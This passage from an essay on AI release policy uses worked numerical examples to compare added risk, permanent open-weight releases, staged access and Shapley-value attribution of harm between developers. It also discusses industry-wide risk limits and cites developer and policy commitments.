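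The objection to it is that every developer can use the same argument. Suppose each release brings 5 units of benefit, and both developers give harm and benefit equal weight. If neither model is out, releasing one would cause 20 units of harm, so both developers hold back. But if a careless employee leaks A, releasing B adds only 2 units of harm, so B's developer releases it. That is the right choice given the leak, but the two models together cause 22 units of harm and bring 10 of benefit, which leaves the world worse off than if neither were available.

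The developers can reach the same bad outcome without a leak if each expects the other to release. Anthropic's conditional commitment is a sensible response, since each developer in the example would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too. The commitment works only if the developers can check on each other.

Counting only added risk also understates the benefit of being the first developer to hold back. When both models are available, withdrawing one prevents 2 units, and then withdrawing the other prevents 20 more. If withdrawing A gives a 20% chance that B's developer will follow, the expected reduction is 2 + (0.2 × 20) = 6 units, three times the 2 units counted for withdrawing A alone. A release can also make rivals more likely to release their own models, so the estimate should include that effect too.

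Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The harm this prevents depends on how soon attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere and on whether other developers also pause.

The argument for release is therefore convincing when anyone can already download an equal model, but much weaker when a rival has only announced one or offers one with safeguards that keep most attackers from using it fully.

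### When a release is permanent

Comparing models on the day of release can understate the risk of an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it later. Suppose A is available only through its developer's website and B is an open-weight model. When B is released, it adds 2 units of harm a year. A year later, A's developer withdraws A. Without B, harm from the two models would now be zero, but with B it is still 20 units a year. Over five years, B adds 2 + (4 × 20) = 82 units, compared with the 5 × 2 = 10 units that the release-day comparison implies.

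If A were also an open-weight model, nobody could withdraw it, and B would add only 10 units over the five years. An open-weight model should therefore be compared with other open-weight models, as Reflection and Meta did. The access term also supports this comparison, because attackers get more out of a model whose safeguards they can remove.

Sometimes a model has no open-weight equal yet but is likely to have one soon. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Suppose model B has no equal, open or closed, and a rival will release an open-weight equal in six months whatever B's developer does. Releasing B's weights now adds 10 units in those six months and 2 units a year afterwards. Over five years that is 19 units, compared with 100 if no rival ever released an equal. "Someone else will do it anyway" can therefore be a fair reason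 to lower an estimate, but only from the date when they do it. Delaying the release by six months would still prevent some harm, particularly if defenders use the time.

Because a mistake is permanent, it also makes sense to collect evidence before releasing the weights. Thinking Machines proposes starting with access through the developer's own service, then widening it in stages as the evidence allows. Until the last stage, the developer can still monitor use and revoke access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness, with decisions based on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent, so an earlier release of a similar model would not be enough to justify a new one.

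### Which rule answers which question

A decision about releasing one model should use added risk, because added risk compares the world with the model to the world without it. The estimate should cover the years the model will remain available and how rivals are likely to react.

Added risk is a poor measure of responsibility. It would assign A's developer 20 units and B's developer 2 for releasing equally dangerous models, just because A came first. Shapley values are better for this, for instance if a regulator wanted AI companies to pay into a fund for victims of attacks. They also reward safeguards that currently prevent little harm:

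| | Total harm | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model has safeguards | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Only A has safeguards | 20.2 | 1.1 | 19.1 |
| Both have safeguards | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When B has no safeguards, A's safeguards reduce the total by only 1.8 units but cut A's Shapley value by 90%. B's value rises to 19.1, which gives its developer a strong reason to add safeguards too. The Shapley value treats all orders of arrival equally, which is a moral choice. Some people would blame the first developer more for making the harm possible, and others would blame the second for going ahead after seeing what happened.

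Share of use is most helpful after an attack, when investigators know which model the attacker used. Developers can also use it to find where their safeguards are failing. But it should not be the basis for deciding whether to withdraw a model, because the users may move to another one.

A limit for the whole industry has to apply to the total. Suppose a regulator would tolerate 10 units a year. A rule that each new model may add at most 2 would allow B to be released after A, even though the total would be 22. The table shows that one developer's safeguards can't bring the total under the limit, but safeguards on both models can. The regulator could use Shapley values to decide how much of the reduction each developer should be responsible for.

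No single company can impose such a limit. Anthropic's policy says that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among leading developers and government intervention. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation. Any limit would have to include the open-weight models that attackers already have. If those add 8 of the 10 units, all future models together can add only 2.
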